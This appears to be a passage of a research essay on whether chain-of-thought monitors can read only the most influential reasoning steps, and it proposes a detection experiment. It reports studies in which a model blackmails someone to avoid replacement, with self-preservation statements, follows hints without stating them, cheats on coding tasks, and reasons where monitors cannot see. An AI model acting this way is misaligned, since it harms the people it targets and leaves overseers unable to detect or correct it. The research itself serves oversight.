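In the pruning experiment by Zhao and colleagues, Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy after losing the lower-scoring half of its steps. Removing 70% shortened the text further but reduced accuracy somewhat. This is the best evidence that a model can do without many of its steps, but it supports skipping only about half of a trace, and a top-5% shortlist would skip 95%.

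Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 traces from which they had removed half the steps. They report that this reduced its reasoning length on MATH by 66%. In their table, however, the length falls from 732 tokens to 488, a reduction of 33% that leaves about 67% of the original length. Accuracy stayed at 88%.

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the smallest set of steps that would still let the model answer correctly. They first cut each trace at the earliest point from which the model could give the right answer, and removed any step that simply stated that answer. They then tried deleting the remaining steps one by one, restoring a step if, without it, the model answered correctly in fewer than four of five attempts or the remaining text became too unlikely. The steps that remained, which they call the core, made up 18% to 31% of the shortened trace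 on average, depending on the model and the problem set.

They suggest that this core may be a better target for monitoring than the full trace. However, the order in which they tried the deletions made surprisingly little difference:

| Order of deletion | Average size of the core |
|---|---|
| Least influential first, by gradients | 18% to 31% |
| Random | 22% to 33% |
| Least important first, according to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% to 43% |

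The gradient order gave a smaller core than the random order in nine of ten combinations of model and problem set, usually by two to four percentage points. Random orders lead to cores of nearly the same size, so a trace probably has many different sets of steps that are each enough for the right answer. A monitor that read only one of these sets might miss the one the model relied on. Finding a core this way also takes far more compute than reading the trace, because the search runs the model after every deletion.

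When steps are redundant, high scores are an especially poor guide to which steps are jointly sufficient. The top five steps might all belong to one half of an argument, while the other half scores close to zero because the model wrote it twice. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses don't fully account for steps with several sufficient causes.

Macar and colleagues measured another form of redundancy, which they call resilience. When they removed a sentence and let the model continue, the same idea often came back later. The usual rerun score then compares a trace that contains the idea with others that also contain it, but in a different place. They therefore kept intervening until the idea no longer came back, and calculated influence from those traces.

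In a scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, the usual scores were fairly uniform across types of sentence, but planning sentences stood out under the stricter measure. How concentrated influence appears can therefore depend on whether the scoring method lets the model repeat itself.

A set of steps that is enough for the model can also be too little for a monitor. A monitor checking for a mistake needs to see algebra that the model can fill in by itself. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression correctly in every rerun. Each step may be logically necessary, but none changes the probability of the answer, so every step scores zero and the shortlist for that trace would be empty.

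### Influence and evidence of misconduct

This problem is more serious when a model misbehaves. Suppose a model decides to cheat on a coding task in every rerun, whichever sentence the researchers replace. Every sentence would score close to zero, even if the trace described the cheating openly. Scores based on reruns work best when the model might have acted differently, so they could be least useful for a model that misbehaves consistently.

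In Macar and colleagues' blackmail experiments, some sentences that look alarming, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", have little influence on the models' final actions. Removing the content of such self-preservation sentences changed the distribution of those actions by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Macar and colleagues conclude that these sentences are more like rationalisations than causes.

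In this scenario, a monitor that read only influential steps could easily miss these sentences about the model's motives, which a safety team would want to see. It might still catch the blackmail, because planning sentences had more influence, and one of them proposes emailing a man named Kyle and threatening to expose his affair.

Influence can also be spread across too many steps for any shortlist to capture. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They took 40 traces in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it, copied the beginning of each into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the copied part got longer, and the increase was usually gradual, so no single sentence would have revealed the hint's influence. The model also wrote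 "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that reading everything can fail as well. They asked models to diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records, with and without one item of the record. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the correct diagnosis when the item is present and $p_0$ the probability when it is missing. The item must have influenced at least a fraction

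$$R = \frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

of the correct responses. If the model is right 50% of the time with the item and 40% without it, for example, $R$ is 20%. A second model then checked how often the traces used the item in their reasoning. If they did so less often than $R$, some of its influence went unstated.

For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct responses, and a record entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never described either influence. Bürger and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning first, so it couldn't have settled on the answer beforehand and then written a justification.

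They also tested whether the influence bypassed the reasoning. When they added the item only at the point where the answer had settled, it had about 7% of its full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore passed through the written reasoning without being stated there as a reason.

These tasks were harmless, and the largest model had 31 billion parameters. But Bürger and colleagues cite earlier research in which monitors reliably caught frontier models cheating on coding tasks. They suggest that monitoring becomes reliable when the behaviour requires a long enough stretch of reasoning. If they are right, selective reading should also work best for such behaviour, because there would be a passage to find.

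The difference between influence and evidence has a mathematical form. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the trace, $O$ the output and $Y$ the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, assume that $Y$ depends only on the output and the prompt, and show that

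$$I(Y;Z \mid X) = I(O;Z \mid X) - I(O;Z \mid X,Y).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one thing helps to predict another. The left side is how much the trace adds to the prompt for predicting misconduct. The first term on the right is how much the trace adds for predicting the output, and the second is the part of this that doesn't help to predict misconduct. For example, a trace might determine a program's whole structure without helping to predict whether the program cheats. Both terms on the right are then large and equal, so the left side is zero.

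Anwar and colleagues also prove that reading the trace can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$. An excerpt can't contain more information about $Y$ than the whole trace, so an ideal monitor can't do better by reading a shortlist of steps than by reading everything. The exception is when the selection itself adds information, as it might if it were based on the model's activations.

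Some reasoning never appears in the trace. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models can solve a growing range of hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., November 2026) links the ability to reason silently to improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

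Influence shares always add up to 100%, so they can't show a drop in the trace's overall influence. If a model did more of its reasoning outside the trace, the Gini coefficient and reading fraction could stay the same while the trace became less useful to a monitor. The mean absolute score would be more likely to fall.

### When selective reading makes sense

Selective reading can still be worthwhile, because the alternative is often to read nothing. A company with the budget to read one trace in ten in full could instead read a tenth of every trace, which might catch more misconduct if the evidence tends to be in the selected parts. The monitor could also read the selected steps first and then read suspicious traces in full, so that it wouldn't have to judge those traces from a poor selection of steps.

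Unlike an ideal monitor, a real one could become more accurate by reading less. Anwar and colleagues expect that today's monitors fail mainly because they misjudge what they read, for instance when a misleading rationalisation distracts them. Leaving out text with no influence might remove some of those distractions, but also the context that shows why an influential sentence is wrong.

An auditor can also learn things from influence scores that aren't apparent from the text. Zhao and colleagues found cases in which a model wrote a correct check of its work but didn't use it and gave the wrong answer. The check might reassure someone who read the whole trace, but a score near zero would be a sign that the model hadn't used it.

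Reading only a few steps is easiest to justify when investigating something that has already gone wrong. The investigator knows which output to explain, has time to score one trace by several methods, and can keep reading if the shortlist isn't enough. A monitor that screens thousands of traces has none of these advantages and may miss evidence without anyone finding out. It should therefore also read a random sample of the unselected passages and record how often they contain evidence.

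### A direct test

The question for a monitor is how many cases of misconduct it catches for a given amount of reading. An experiment could measure this as follows:

1. Collect traces from agents that did and did not misbehave, with labels based on what the agents did, not on what they wrote.
2. Fix several reading budgets, such as 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of each trace's tokens.
3. Give the same monitor the agent's output and a different selection of the trace in each condition.
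4. For each condition and budget, set the monitor's alarm threshold so that it flags 1% of a separate set of harmless traces.
5. Plot the detection rate against the number of tokens read, counting the cost of selection.

| Text from the trace | Purpose of the condition |
|---|---|
| None | Measures what the output alone gives away |
| Highest-influence chunks | Tests the proposed shortlist |
| Random passages, equal in number and length | Tests whether influence is a useful guide |
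| The end of the trace | Tests whether a simple rule does as well |
| Chunks that a cheap monitor finds suspicious | Tests selection aimed directly at misconduct |
| Everything | Shows what the monitor can achieve with the full trace |

The fixed false-alarm rate matters because a monitor could otherwise catch more misconduct by flagging more traces. Fixing the rate also requires many harmless traces. At a 1% rate, 1,000 harmless traces produce about 10 false alarms, give or take 3, while 10,000 produce about 100, give or take 10.

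Random reading may be harder to beat than it seems. If incriminating text appears in $m$ places scattered through a trace, reading a random fraction $b$ finds at least one of them with probability of about

$$1-(1-b)^m.$$

A monitor that reads 5% of a trace's sentences at random will find a single incriminating sentence 5% of the time. If the trace contains twenty incriminating sentences, the monitor will find at least one 64% of the time, so a shortlist of the same length that catches 64% of these traces is no better than chance.

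The same data could test the concentration statistics. If a low effective fraction means that a monitor can read less, the monitor should need fewer tokens to do as well as it does with the full trace when the effective fraction is low than when it is high. If it needs the same number in both cases, the statistic doesn't help to set a reading budget, however well it satisfies the axioms.

Du and colleagues come closest to this test. They measure how well a selector performs when only a few steps can be inspected, but the selector looks for influential steps, not misconduct. Zhao and colleagues vary how much of the trace remains and measure whether the model can still solve the problem. Bürger and colleagues measure whether monitoring reveals hidden influences, but only with the full text. The papers by Chang and by Nikankin and colleagues propose shorter targets for inspection, but both use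 mathematics problems, where there was no misconduct to detect. None of these five papers compares detection rates for reading selected steps, random steps and the full trace.
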